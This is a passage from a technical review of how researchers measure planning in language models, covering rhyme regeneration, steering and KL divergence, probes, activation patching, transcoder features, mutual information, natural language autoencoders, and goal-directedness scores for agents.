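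Rhyme rates show whether a model reached a rhyme, but not whether the rest of the line led there. Maar and colleagues' regeneration score addresses this:

1. The model writes a second line to follow a first line ending in, for example, "brick".
2. The researcher deletes the first line, so that nothing in the prompt calls for a rhyme.
3. The researcher deletes the last word of the second line.
4. The model fills the gap, and the researcher counts how often the new word belongs to the original rhyme family.

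One example line is "And stood for years, enduring every trick", which rhymes with "brick" in the first line. If the model chose "enduring every" because it led to "trick", those words should still favour "trick" after "brick" is removed. If the model improvised, it needed the first line to find the rhyme, so the words it fills in after the removal should rhyme with "brick" only at the chance level.

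Maar and colleagues estimate chance from how often the refilled word belongs to one of the other rhyme families. All their models beat it. This baseline corrects for some endings being more common than others, as long as the researcher averages over families. Suppose a model refills with an "-ight" word 12 per cent of the time and an "-oat" word 2 per cent of the time, whatever the line. With only these two families, the average score and chance are both 7 per cent, which correctly shows no planning. But a researcher who looked at "-ight" alone would compare 12 per cent with 2 per cent and wrongly infer planning. For a single family, the right comparison is between the rate of "-ight" words in lines written to rhyme with "night" and the rate in lines written for other rhymes.

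Topic is harder to control for. A first line that ends in "night" is often about darkness, so the second line may mention stars, which leads easily to "light". A fluent writer would therefore beat chance without planning the rhyme. The baseline does not correct for this, because lines written for other rhyme families have other topics. A better test would use pairs of first lines that are identical except for the last word, a design Jacopin used in a different experiment. The last words would still differ in meaning, so the test should average over many words in each family.

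Keeping the lines that failed to rhyme is also important. An improvising model will rhyme more often when its earlier words happen to leave room for a rhyme, so in an analysis of only the lines that rhymed, those words will seem to have prepared for the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge that this kind of selection inflated one of their comparisons.

Their version of the test keeps the rhyme signal in place. They took two second lines, one the model wrote without steering and one it wrote while steered towards a new rhyme. They removed the last word from each and had the model complete both while steering it towards the new rhyme. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often in both, so the steered line was no better prepared for it. This is a demanding test, because a model that still receives the rhyme signal can end even an unprepared line with the rhyme. The test could therefore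 miss weak preparation that Maar and colleagues' score might detect.

### Comparing probabilities with and without steering

Regeneration scores only the end of the line. To see changes earlier in the line, Maar and colleagues feed a model a couplet it has already written and record its next-token distribution at every position in the second line. They then repeat the run with a steering vector added at the end of the first line, which pushes the model towards another rhyme family. The text is identical in both runs, so sampling noise cannot explain a difference between the distributions.

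One way to compare the distributions is to see whether the most probable token has changed. Another is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_v P(v)\ln\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)},$$

where $P$ is the unsteered distribution and $Q$ the steered one. The divergence is zero when they are identical and grows as $Q$ takes probability away from the tokens that $P$ favoured. Maar and colleagues count a divergence above 1 as high.

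Suppose that the second line is "It stood through every trick", that steering pushes towards rhymes with "pain", and that only two tokens are possible at each position. These probabilities are invented:

| Token in the line | Alternative | Probability of the line's token, unsteered | Steered | Top token changes? | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It | And | 0.70 | 0.60 | No | 0.02 |
| stood | braved | 0.55 | 0.45 | Yes | 0.02 |
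| through | against | 0.90 | 0.60 | No | 0.23 |
| every | wind | 0.80 | 0.10 | Yes | 1.36 |
| trick | pain | 0.95 | 0.05 | Yes | 2.65 |

At "every", for instance, the divergence is $0.8\ln(0.8/0.1)+0.2\ln(0.2/0.9)=1.66-0.30=1.36$. The line then gets these scores:

- **Top-token change:** 3 of the 5 positions, or 60 per cent.
- **Divergence share:** 2 of the 5 positions, or 40 per cent.
- **First-divergence position:** the share of the line that comes after the first change. The top token first changes at "stood", with three tokens to go, which gives 60 per cent. The divergence first exceeds 1 at "every", with one token to go, which gives 20 per cent.

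Whether the model seems to prepare early or late depends on which kind of change the researcher counts. At "stood", two nearly equal options swapped places, so the probabilities barely changed. Maar and colleagues show a real case in Gemma 3 27B, where steering changed the most likely word after "Now" from "it" to "all" while the divergence stayed below 1.

The threshold of 1 is arbitrary. In the example, a threshold of 0.2 would raise the divergence share to 60 per cent, and one of 1.5 would cut it to 20 per cent and move the first divergence to the last word. The divergence is also asymmetric. Suppose the model has only two possible tokens. If steering lowers the probability of one from 98 to 50 per cent, the divergence is 0.60, but if steering raises it from 50 to 98 per cent, the divergence is 1.27 and counts as high. Researchers should therefore report the share at several thresholds,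 or report the average divergence alongside the share.

Including the last word also inflates the scores. If steering changed only the rhyme word, there would be no sign of backward planning, yet a five-token line would still score 20 per cent on both shares and a ten-token line 10 per cent. Scores meant to show backward planning should exclude every token of the rhyme word.

Maar and colleagues checked whether steering might be promoting a shared final token instead of a rhyme, which could happen if every word in a rhyme family ended in the same token. Between 51 and 72 per cent of the rhyming words were single tokens, depending on the model family, and the words that were split often ended in different tokens. For example, Gemma 2 divides "flair" into "fla" and "ir", and "glare" into "g" and "lare". Restricting the test to first lines that ended in a single-token word hardly changed the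 rhyme and regeneration rates.

### How far these scores depend on steering

Researchers compute top-token change, divergence share and first-divergence position from probabilities, but all three measure the effect of an intervention. A model that plans will score low if the steering vector is poor, and a vector that is too strong may disturb the whole line even in a model that does not plan. Agreement between these scores and a steering success rate only weakly supports either, because both depend on the same vector.

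Vectors also differ greatly in length between models. Maar and colleagues multiply theirs by 1.5 in every model. Jacopin repeated the procedure on three models and found vector lengths of 4.0, 11.5 and 116.1, so the same multiplier produced disturbances of very different sizes. Dividing each vector by its length would not fully solve this, since models also differ in how strongly they respond to a disturbance of a given size.

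Jacopin's "around" experiment shows that the first-divergence position could be very misleading. The injection at the line break almost always changed the first word of the line but did not redirect the rhyme. First divergence would count this as planning from the start of the line, although the injection had only affected the next token. Maar and colleagues steer with whole rhyme families, mostly at the last word of the first line, so their scores may not have this problem, but it is worth checking. Steering with a random vector of the same length would show how much change any disturbance causes.

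Hanna and Ameisen included a useful control of this kind. They counted how many tokens a steered line shared with the original before diverging, and compared that with the same count for lines sampled without steering. Steering changed the line more than ordinary sampling did in the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, but not in the two smallest models.

### Measures that use no intervention

Changing the prompt instead of the activations avoids these problems. For articles, a researcher can compare the probability of "an" when the prompt describes an accountant with its probability when the prompt describes a biologist. If "an" has a probability of 40 per cent for the accountant and 5 per cent for the biologist, and "a" has the rest, greedy decoding writes "a" both times. The model then fails the agreement test even though its probabilities distinguish the two. For couplets, the researcher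 can compare the probability of the same second line after two first lines with different rhymes. Both comparisons assume that the prompts differ only in the word the model is supposed to prepare for, which is hard to arrange.

Resampling tracks when an outcome becomes settled. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) introduced the method and defined a forking token as one that would lead to a very different outcome if exchanged. Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Forking Fast*, start from a greedily decoded answer. At each position they take every possible next token with a probability of at least 5 per cent, sample many continuations from it, and record the final answers. Weighting these by the token's probability gives an outcome distribution $o_t$ for position $t$. They measure the change between neighbouring positions by total variation distance,

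$$\mathrm{TVD}(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_k|p_k-q_k|,$$

and call a position a forking point if the distance exceeds a threshold, for which they try 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20.

For the carrot couplet, the outcome would be the rhyme word. If "rabbit" already dominated at the line break, the model would seem to have committed early, whereas a sudden rise after "starving" would suggest a late commitment. The method needs many samples. With 200 samples, Bigelow and colleagues found that two independent runs differed by about 0.045 on average, and the noise shrank roughly with the square root of the number of samples. With 20 samples, the average difference should therefore be about 0.14, which is enough to cross their lowest threshold even where there is no real fork. They tested only multiple-choice questions and two 8-billion-parameter models, so nobody yet knows how well the method works on poems.

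An early, stable outcome is harder to interpret. In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) sampled 100 answers to each of 80 prompts. Models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's ratings shape the model's answers, repeated the same long phrases in the same order across answers. On average, the most common ten-word sequence for a prompt appeared in 60 per cent of the answers. Li and colleagues interpreted these phrases as an implicit blueprint, and found that the repetition remained when they matched the models' overall variety of wording to that of base models.

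Matching variety does not rule out the simpler explanation that RLHF taught the models stock phrases. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) measures how concentrated a model's output is with a branching factor, the exponential of its average entropy per token. A model that always chose between two equally likely tokens would have a branching factor of 2. Alignment tuning sharply concentrates probability early in the output, so a tuned model's answer may become predictable sooner simply because fewer continuations remain. A low branching factor is therefore compatible with both planning and always giving the same canned reply.

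Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, tested for a hidden commitment more directly. They asked a model to think of a number from 1 to 10 without revealing it, then asked in separate trials whether it was 1, whether it was 2, and so on. If the model has fixed a number $x$ before hearing the question and answers honestly, it says yes to number $i$ only when $x=i$, so

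$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} P(\text{yes to } i)=\sum_{i=1}^{10}P(x=i)=1.$$

In 200 trials per number on 17 models from 2024 and 2025, more than half of the models had sums below 0.05 because they nearly always answered no. These models either had not committed to a number or were not answering honestly.

A sum near 1 is much weaker evidence. With ten numbers, a model that said yes to each one 10 per cent of the time would score exactly 1 without choosing anything. One version of GPT-4o scored 1.09 with ten numbers, but 2.18 with three and 0.08 with twenty, so the ten-number result looks like a coincidence. Lowering the temperature, which makes sampling less random, or restricting sampling to the most likely tokens changed its ten-number sum to between 0.84 and 1.25.

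The pattern of answers is a stricter test than the sum. A transformer computes the same activations whenever it reads the same text, so if the conversation before the question is identical in every trial, any number stored there must also be the same. A model that answers truthfully should then say yes to one number every time and never to the others. At the default temperature, GPT-4o said yes to 7 in about 60 per cent of trials and to 6 in 20 per cent, which does not fit a single stored choice.

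### Why success is weak evidence of planning

Given the carrot line from the Anthropic study, the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". A rhyme score would give this line the same mark as Claude's line about the starving rabbit. But in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani and colleagues found no feature that met their criteria for planning at any point in Gemma's line. Features that promoted "habit" mattered only at the final token, where cues from the sound of the first line and the phrase "had to grab" seem to have combined. Rhyme scores can also be too low. Maar and colleagues saw models produce a suitable rhyme before the line had come to a natural end, and a score based on the last word can miss that rhyme.

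Better scoring cannot fully remove this problem, because two models that assign the same probabilities to every next token will get the same score on any measure that uses only unaltered text and probabilities, even if one plans and the other looks up its probabilities in a table. Much of the text that models learn from was written by people who planned, so a model that imitates it well will often seem to plan too. Success is stronger evidence of planning when the task is unlike anything in training and the important choice comes long before its benefit appears. Under these conditions, which short couplets do not meet very well, a model is less likely to have learned the right words by imitation.

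*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two reasons why a model's current computation might help it predict later tokens. The first, called breadcrumbs, doesn't involve planning: what the model computes to predict the next token also happens to help with later ones. The second is pre-caching, where the model computes something now because it will be useful later, even if it doesn't help with the next token.

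To separate the two, they trained "myopic" models, in which an error at a later token doesn't adjust the computations at earlier positions, as it does in ordinary training. They called the resulting loss in predictive performance the myopia gap. In one setting of an artificial task that rewarded storing results for later, an ordinary model had an error of 0.003 and a myopic model had an error of 1.03, close to the 1.26 of a model that always outputs zero. On natural language, the gap was small for models the size of GPT-2, which suggests the breadcrumbs explanation, but it was larger in larger models.

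Measuring the myopia gap requires no steering, but it requires training a second model. The gap also does not measure latent planning as Hanna and Ameisen define it. A model can store a useful calculation without having chosen any future word. It can also plan in a way that myopic training would still reward, because representing "accountant" early helps it predict "an", the next token.

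## Reading and altering activations

Researchers can read or alter a model's activations to find out whether it had already represented "accountant" when it wrote "an". The text alone cannot show this. Reading the activations takes less work, but only altering them can show that the model uses the information.

### Probes and the animal story

Dong and colleagues gave language models the first sentence of a children's story and asked them to add a sentence introducing an animal. When the story began with a big car named Dependable, one model introduced "a chatty parrot". The researchers tried to predict the animal from the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

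The simplest tool for this is a linear probe. For each possible answer $c$ it has a list of weights $\mathbf{w}_c$ and a constant $b_c$. It converts a hidden state $\mathbf{h}$ into probabilities with the softmax function, the same one that language models apply to their token scores:

$$P(c\mid \mathbf{h})=\frac{e^{\mathbf{w}_c\cdot\mathbf{h}+b_c}}{\sum_{c'}e^{\mathbf{w}_{c'}\cdot\mathbf{h}+b_{c'}}}.$$

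Suppose the possible answers are fox, owl, rabbit and squirrel, and the probe computes scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0 for them from a hidden state. It then assigns the fox a probability of 61 per cent. Researchers fit the probe's weights on stories where they know the animal, leave the language model unchanged, and test the probe on other stories.

A linear probe can only compute weighted sums of the numbers in the hidden state. Dong and colleagues used probes with an extra layer between the hidden state and the softmax, so their probes can combine the numbers in more complicated ways. A more powerful probe can find information that a linear probe misses, but it may also compute part of the answer itself. For example, if the hidden state encodes only that a story is set in a forest at night, the probe can still learn to predict "owl".

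Control tasks, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019, test for this by training the probe to predict labels that the model does not need to compute. For the animal story, a researcher could randomly assign an animal to each character's name, so that every story about Lily is labeled "fox" and every story about Ben "owl", whatever the model writes. If the probe predicts these labels in new stories almost as well as it predicts the real animals, it can learn arbitrary associations with the prompt, and its success with the real animals reveals little about the model. Dong and colleagues found that their probes stopped improving at fairly small sizes, around 32 units in the extra layer for the animal task. This suggests that the information is fairly easy to extract, but it does not replace a control task.

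A control task would not rule out that the probe relies on the story's setting, so researchers also need to compare the probe with a predictor that uses only the prompt's text. Dong and colleagues compared their probes with random guessing, which is much easier to beat. Their probes also beat guessing on a second collection of stories, so they had not just learned the quirks of the first. But the setting could still explain this result, because a forest probably makes a fox more likely in both collections.

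A successful probe shows that a hidden state contains information about the later text in a form the probe can extract, but not that the model computed this information for later use or ever uses it. A failed probe shows less, because the information may be at another position or in a form that the probe could not learn to extract from its training examples.

Hanna and Ameisen repeated the animal experiment with 1,000 first sentences from the same collection. They kept the stories with the four most common animals, usually at least 600 stories, and trained probes on 60 per cent of them. They scored the probes with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of "fox" predictions that are correct with the share of fox stories the probe identifies. Guessing among four animals would score 0.25 at best. On Llama-3 8B, one of the models Dong and colleagues had used, the probes scored about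 0.6 to 0.7 at every layer except the first. Probes scored near 0.6 on Qwen3 8B and 32B, and below 0.5 on the other Qwen3 models. The original finding clearly replicates, but small differences between layers mean little. With 600 stories, the test set would have only 120, and an accuracy of 65 per cent would have a standard error of about 4 points.

### Patching the animal story

Activation patching tests whether the model uses what the probe found. Hanna and Ameisen did it as follows:

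1. They paired each prompt, the recipient, with a random donor prompt that had led the same model to write about a different animal.
2. They ran the donor prompt and saved the hidden state at its last token from every layer.
3. They ran the recipient prompt with these hidden states in place of its own, and let the model write the next sentence.
4. They counted how often the new sentence contained the donor's animal, and how often it contained any animal other than the recipient's original one.

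Because they patched every layer, the patch replaced everything the recipient had computed at that position. If the plan for the animal was stored there, the donor's animal should have appeared. It appeared in under 10 per cent of cases in every model they tested, although Llama-3 8B responded more than the others. The animal changed, whether to the donor's or to any other, in under 30 per cent of cases.

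Some of those matches may also be due to chance, because the donors' animals came from a set of four and a patch that merely disturbed the model's choice would sometimes produce the donor's animal. The patch also forces the recipient to begin with the first token of the donor's sentence, and a different opening may lead to a different animal. Adding that token to the recipient's prompt without patching would show how many of the changes come from the opening alone.

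Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the features behind the probe's success have little causal relevance. They acknowledge that several features might jointly determine the animal, in which case a researcher would have to alter all of them. The patch replaced only one position, and every later token could still attend to the rest of the original prompt, so a plan with copies at several positions would survive. But a model that had no plan and chose the animal only on reaching the noun, by attending to the story, would produce the same result.

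A wider patch could help separate these explanations. In Hanna and Ameisen's prompt, the request for an animal comes after the story's first sentence and has the same wording every time. Because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, the model cannot have planned an answer to the request while processing the story. Any plan formed before the model starts to write must therefore be in the activations at the request tokens or the formatting tokens after them. A researcher could patch all of these activations at once and leave those at the story sentence unchanged. If the original animal still appeared, the model would be choosing it later, from the story. If the donor's animal appeared, the researcher would still have to check that the patch had carried over a plan for the animal and not just the donor's setting.

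A plan spread over several positions remains possible until someone runs that test, but that possibility does not make the original evidence sound. Dong and colleagues took a probe's success at the end of the prompt as strong evidence of planning, and they left open whether the representations influence what the model writes. Replacing everything at that position rarely brought the donor's animal into the text, so the representations at the last token seem mostly not to influence it.

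Patching results in general have the same asymmetry. If a patch makes the model output the donor's word, the patched location carries something that helps produce that word, though this may be a topic or an input word rather than a plan. A failed patch shows that changing this location alone is not enough to alter the output.

### Measuring a whole prompt with mutual information

If a plan is spread over a prompt, a measure of it should cover every position. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) compress all the prompt's hidden states, from every layer but the last, into a single code. An encoder network turns the hidden states into one vector, and the nearest entry in a learned list of vectors becomes the code. A decoder network is trained to reconstruct the hidden states from the code, which favours codes that preserve the main differences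 between prompts.

They then compress the final-layer hidden state at each later token in the same way and calculate the mutual information between the two codes:

$$I(Z_A;Z_B)=\sum_{a,b}p(a,b)\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}.$$

Mutual information measures how much knowing one code reduces uncertainty about the other. Suppose each code can take two equally likely values. If the later code matches the earlier one every time, they share 1 bit. If it matches 90 per cent of the time, they share 0.53 bits, and if it matches half the time, they share none. If the later code is always the opposite of the earlier one, they also share 1 bit, because mutual information captures any statistical dependence.

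Ustaomeroglu and colleagues use this approach mainly because it avoids training a probe to predict a chosen answer. But they still have to train the compressor, and the size of its list limits how much information the codes can share. They therefore divide each value by the largest one in the same analysis and compare values only within an experiment. They also say they do not interpret mutual information as a direct measure of planning.

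Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained small networks with the GPT-3 Small architecture on two artificial tasks. In one, the network continued sentences from an invented grammar. The prompt shared the most information with the first token the network wrote, and about a fifth as much with the token ten places later. In the other task, the prompt listed the connections in a graph in random order, and the network had to write a path from a fixed start to a fixed goal. Here the shared information did not fade. On the shorter paths, which had two intermediate nodes, the prompt shared more information with the second node than with the first. They suggest that the network may work backwards from the goal, as a person might. They conclude that the planning horizon, meaning how far ahead the network computes, depends on the task.

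At least part of this difference has a simpler explanation. The list of connections almost determines the path, whereas a grammar allows many continuations, so later words depend increasingly on what the network has already written. The network can also attend to the prompt again when it writes each node, so the later hidden state would share information with the prompt even if the network had prepared nothing in advance.

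Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also used the graphs to test whether a network represents answers it does not give. Each graph had two correct paths and a decoy path that shared no nodes with them. For the graphs that the network solved, they measured how much information the prompt's code shared with the unused correct path and divided this by the amount it shared with the decoy. They did this for networks trained to predict one token at a time and for networks trained to predict several.

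| Task | Training | Unused path relative to decoy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paths of four nodes | One token | 7.60 | 0.92 |
| Paths of four nodes | Several tokens | 6.29 | 0.88 |
| Paths of six nodes | One token | 1.45 | 0.60 |
| Paths of six nodes | Several tokens | 1.82 | 0.85 |

Every ratio is above 1, so the networks represented the unused path more strongly than the decoy. In both tasks, the more accurate network had the higher ratio. But accuracy cannot explain the drop in the ratio between tasks, since the networks trained on several tokens were about equally accurate on short and long paths. Longer paths may be harder to represent in advance, or harder to compress into a single code.

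It is less clear that the networks considered alternatives. When a graph has two correct paths, the input does not determine which one the answer will take, so ordinary next-token training presumably rewards a network for giving some probability to the first step of each. The network would then need some information about the unused path just to predict the next node. A stricter test would leave the first step out of the path's code.

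High mutual information shows that early and later computations depend on each other across many prompts, but not which causes which or what happens on any single prompt. Low mutual information may mean that there is no such dependence or that the compression removed it. Compressing thousands of numbers into one code could easily remove a plan for a particular word.

### Steering a model towards another answer

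Steering adds a vector to a hidden state and leaves the rest of the run alone. Maar and colleagues make their vectors from the difference between two averages. If $P_1$ is a set of questions whose answer is "eye" and $P_2$ a set whose answer is "heart", the vector for layer $\ell$ and position $i$ is

$$\mathbf{s}_{\ell,i}=m\left(\frac{1}{|P_2|}\sum_{p\in P_2}\mathbf{h}_{\ell,i}(p)-\frac{1}{|P_1|}\sum_{p\in P_1}\mathbf{h}_{\ell,i}(p)\right),$$

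where $m$ is their multiplier of 1.5. Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, with an average of (1, 3) for "eye" questions and (2, 1) for "heart" questions. The difference is (1, −2), so the researcher would add (1.5, −3) to the hidden state of a new question. Averaging removes most of what is peculiar to individual questions, and the subtraction removes what the two sets share.

Maar and colleagues used 20 nouns, half of which take "an", and paired each with a noun of a similar kind that takes the other article. They built each vector from 13 questions per noun and tested it on other questions. Some test questions clearly pointed to one noun, while others, such as "What large mammal is endangered?", suited both nouns in the pair. They added the vector at a single position near the end of the question, before the model began to answer.

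Steering made the target noun more common, especially on questions that suited both nouns. It also changed the article in all 23 models, which had between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. Steering from a noun such as "eye" towards one such as "heart" made "an" less common and "a" more common, and steering in the other direction had the opposite effect. Maar and colleagues interpret the change in the noun as forward planning and the change in the article as backward planning.

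The evidence for backward planning is weaker than it looks, because the vector contains every average difference between the two sets of questions. The "eye" questions lead to "an" as well as "eye". If the model has already started to prepare the article at that position, the vector will include information about the article, and steering could change the article without first changing the planned noun. Once the model has written "a", the word "eye" no longer fits, so the change of article could also cause some of the changes of noun. A useful control would be to steer between two nouns that take the same article and check that the article stays the same.

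Maar and colleagues' verb experiment suggests that this concern is real. Their strongest model, Gemma 3 27B, answered questions such as how many keys are left, where the answer contains "is 1" or "are 3". When the right answer was 1 and they steered towards 3, the verb changed in 52.8 per cent of cases but the number never did, so the vector seems to have acted on the verb alone. When the right answer was 3 and they steered towards 1, the verb changed in only 9.4 per cent of cases and the number in 9.0 per cent. The prompt about seven keys, on which steering often changed both, was therefore exceptional.

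In the noun experiment, Maar and colleagues tried steering at three positions and across the middle 80 per cent of each model's layers, and reported the best combination. The best of many attempts will look better than a typical one, so researchers should choose the location with one set of questions and measure the effect with another. Success on the second set shows that changing the hidden state in that direction can change the later text, but not that the model normally uses that direction. Failure may only mean that the vector or the location was a poor choice.

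### Articles, verbs and sparse features

To find out whether the noun itself affects the article, a researcher needs to alter the representation of "accountant" without altering whatever represents "an". Hanna and Ameisen attempted this with transcoders. A transcoder is a network trained to imitate one feed-forward step of a language model through a long list of features, most of which are zero on any given input. From the step's input $\mathbf{h}$ it computes the features $\mathbf{z}$, and from these it estimates the step's output:

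$$\mathbf{z}=f(W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{h}+\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \text{estimated output}=W_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{z}+\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}.$$

Their transcoders had 163,840 features each. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the tokens it makes more likely. To ablate a feature, they set its value to zero, which gives a new list $\mathbf{z}'$, and add $W_{\text{dec}}(\mathbf{z}'-\mathbf{z})$ to the output of the real feed-forward step. To boost a feature, they multiply its value instead.

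Hanna and Ameisen applied this to the article and verb tests in Qwen3 models. They measured recall, the share of cases calling for a given word in which the model wrote it. Every model did well on the common forms, "a" and "are". The rarer forms separated the models by size:

| Model size (parameters) | Recall of "an" | Recall of "is" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | Zero, as they always write "a" | Close to zero |
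| 4 billion | Partial | Just below chance |
| 8 billion | Partial, but higher | Perfect |
| 14 billion | Above 0.8 | Perfect |

When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the correct article, even the smallest models often wrote the expected noun, so an inability to produce the noun does not explain the smaller models' failures. Models above 4 billion parameters wrote it more than 80 per cent of the time. When they supplied the wrong article, the best models still wrote the expected noun 30 to 40 per cent of the time.

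They counted a feature as a planning feature if it was active on the last word of the prompt and either made the expected noun more likely or responded strongly to texts that contained it. They ablated these features where a model had chosen the right article, and boosted them to five times their usual values where it had chosen the wrong one. When the correct article was "an", ablation made it less likely and boosting made it much more likely. Neither had much effect when the correct article was "a". Boosting also worked in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, which suggests that these models have a weaker version of the same mechanism. These smaller models had far fewer planning features active when they got "an" wrong than when they got it right.

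A model may represent "biologist" even if there is no effect on "a". "A" is the usual article in English, so a model that writes it by default needs the noun only when the correct article is "an". A planning score based on articles should therefore use only the "an" cases, since the "a" cases mostly measure the default.

Two further tests help to rule out other explanations for the effect. Boosting random active features did not improve the choice of article, and ablating them only occasionally did harm, so general disturbance does not explain the result. The second test addresses a problem that remains open for Maar and colleagues' vectors. The "accountant" feature adds a vector to the residual stream, and that vector might directly raise the score of "an", so that the model chooses the right article without working back from the noun. Hanna and Ameisen therefore boosted or ablated the planning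 features again but froze all the other features, leaving only the direct effect. The effects became much weaker, and boosting now did harm as often as it helped. Most of the influence must therefore pass through later features, and Hanna and Ameisen identified some that specifically promote "a" or "an".

Hanna and Ameisen also consider whether the model stores "an accountant" as a single long word, in which case choosing the article would involve no planning. They reply that the verb test gives similar results, and that nobody would expect a model to store "is 1" as one word. Their reply seems right, although both tests involve planning only one word ahead.

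The results did not extend fully to other languages. In Spanish, where the choice of "el" or "la" depends on the noun's gender, no model reached a recall above 0.6 for "la". The interventions had little effect, mainly because the researchers found few planning features to alter. In Chinese, a noun requires a particular measure word before it, like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". With ten example sentences, Hanna and Ameisen replaced the planning features of one noun with those of another. The measure word switched to the expected one in about 20 per cent of cases in the smallest model and 52 per cent in the largest. Direct effects alone achieved about half as much, so the noun's features may partly promote the measure word directly.

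Of the experiments covered here, the English article test provides the best evidence that a model prepares for a word it has not yet written. The ablations are more convincing than the boosts because they remove something that was active in a normal run. If removing a feature lowers the probability of "an" more than removing random features does, the model was using that feature on that prompt. If removing it has no effect, the model may not use the feature, or other features may compensate for its loss.

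### False positives and false negatives

An intervention can create a plan that the model would not otherwise have formed. Hanna and Ameisen had models continue fragments of children's stories, which they chose because the models were unlikely to be planning much in them. They boosted features that promote a particular word, such as "night" or "dream", to between three and seven times their usual values. A sentence about a girl who saw a cat and started to follow it became one in which she "saw a cat in the night", and other stories acquired a "recurring dream". The models fitted the surrounding words to the promoted word, which shows that they can prepare for a word when researchers activate the right feature, but not that they do so without intervention.

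In the same experiment, some interventions were so strong that the outputs repeated the target word until they made no sense. Even in the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10 per cent of outputs contained the target word, stayed coherent up to that point and adapted the earlier words to suit it. Very strong steering can push activations outside the range they reach on ordinary text, where the model's behaviour is poor evidence of how it normally works. Researchers can guard against this by comparing the altered values with those from unaltered runs, testing several strengths, and counting only coherent text as a success. Patching carries less of this risk because each hidden state comes from a real run, although the model might never produce that state in the context where the researcher puts it.

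False negatives often occur because the network has a backup route. When Maar and colleagues stopped Gemma 3 27B from attending to just one of two positions that carry the rhyme, it still rhymed well, whichever one they blocked. Its rhyming got much worse only when they blocked both at once. A researcher who blocked only one position would have concluded that it did not matter. This makes the reply to the animal experiment more plausible, and it suggests testing that reply by removing candidate locations in combination rather than one at a time.

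Feature methods can also miss a plan because the transcoder has no feature for it. In the verb test, Hanna and Ameisen found planning features for the number 1 more often than for larger numbers. They could not tell whether the models represent small numbers differently or the transcoders had missed the features for larger ones. The Chinese experiment suggests one way to check. Features for particular measure words were often absent, yet altering the noun's features still changed the measure word, by more than their direct effect could explain. Some later step must have passed on the influence, even though the transcoders had no feature for it. Low scores for Spanish, or for a model with poor transcoders, may therefore be partly due to the transcoders.

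### Translating activations into text

A probe's output is limited to the answers that a researcher has defined in advance. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool from Anthropic without this limit. One copy of a language model turns a hidden state into a short text, and another turns that text back into a hidden state. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original. Nobody has to supply the correct description, so the text can mention a plan that the researcher had not thought to look for.

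Researchers can also use the tool to steer the model. They edit the text, reconstruct a hidden state from the original and edited versions, and steer with the difference between the two states. When the team changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description of a couplet, Claude Opus 4.6 switched to the new rhyme about half the time. That might only show that mentioning mice in the description makes the word "mouse" more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. The team asked the model for an odd number, but its instructions indicated that even numbers earned a reward, and it almost always gave an even one. They then changed the reward to a penalty in the description. Steering with this edit made odd answers much more common and worked better than steering with a random vector, although the edit did not mention any particular number.

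Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who built the tool, found that its descriptions make false claims about the input at a substantial rate, which did not fall during training. One description quoted a line about a white jacket that did not appear in the prompt. General themes were right more often than specific details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account of the tool, warns that the same kind of error could affect claims about the model's reasoning, which nobody can check against the text. The company therefore checks findings with other methods before fully trusting them.

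For measuring planning, the tool has the weakness of a powerful probe in an extreme form, because the network that writes the description is itself a capable language model. If a hidden state reveals that the text is a poem whose first line ends in "grab it", this network could produce "rabbit" even if the model under study had not. The reconstructions also capture only about 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the hidden states, so a description may omit a plan that is present.

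The tool also takes a lot of compute, because it generates hundreds of tokens for every hidden state it describes. At present it is more useful for suggesting which plans to look for than for scoring how much a model plans. A researcher who reads "rabbit" in a description can then test for that plan with patching or ablation.

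## Measuring goal-directedness in agents

Each of the three formal measures of goal-directedness compares an agent with a reference, which largely determines what a high score means. Everitt and colleagues use the best performance that the agent's own abilities allow. MacDermott and colleagues use the behaviour they expect from an agent pursuing a stated goal, and Xu and Rivera use policies drawn at random.

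### Performance relative to ability

Everitt and colleagues define goal-directedness as

$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[R]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{able}}]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}.$$

$R$ is the agent's return, the total reward it earns on a task, such as the height of a tower it builds. $R_{\text{random}}$ is the return from choosing actions at random, and $R_{\text{able}}$ is the return the agent would get if it fully used its abilities.

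Suppose random choices produce a 14 cm tower on average, and an agent that can build an 18 cm tower builds a 17 cm one. It scores (17 − 14)/(18 − 14) = 0.75. A weaker agent that builds a 16 cm tower, the tallest it can, scores (16 − 14)/(16 − 14) = 1, which is higher even though its tower is shorter. A score above 1 would mean that the researchers had underestimated the agent's abilities.

Estimating $R_{\text{able}}$ is the hard part, and Everitt and colleagues do it by splitting a task into parts. In their Information Gathering task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of the available blocks, which are between 5 and 10 cm high. It can measure each block any number of times, but the noise in the readings has a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the block's height. In a separate task, the model only has to estimate the height of one block, and the researchers record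 its errors. They then simulate 10,000 attempts at the full task. Each simulation adds recorded errors to the true heights and stacks the two blocks with the largest resulting estimates. The average height of these towers is the estimate of $R_{\text{able}}$.

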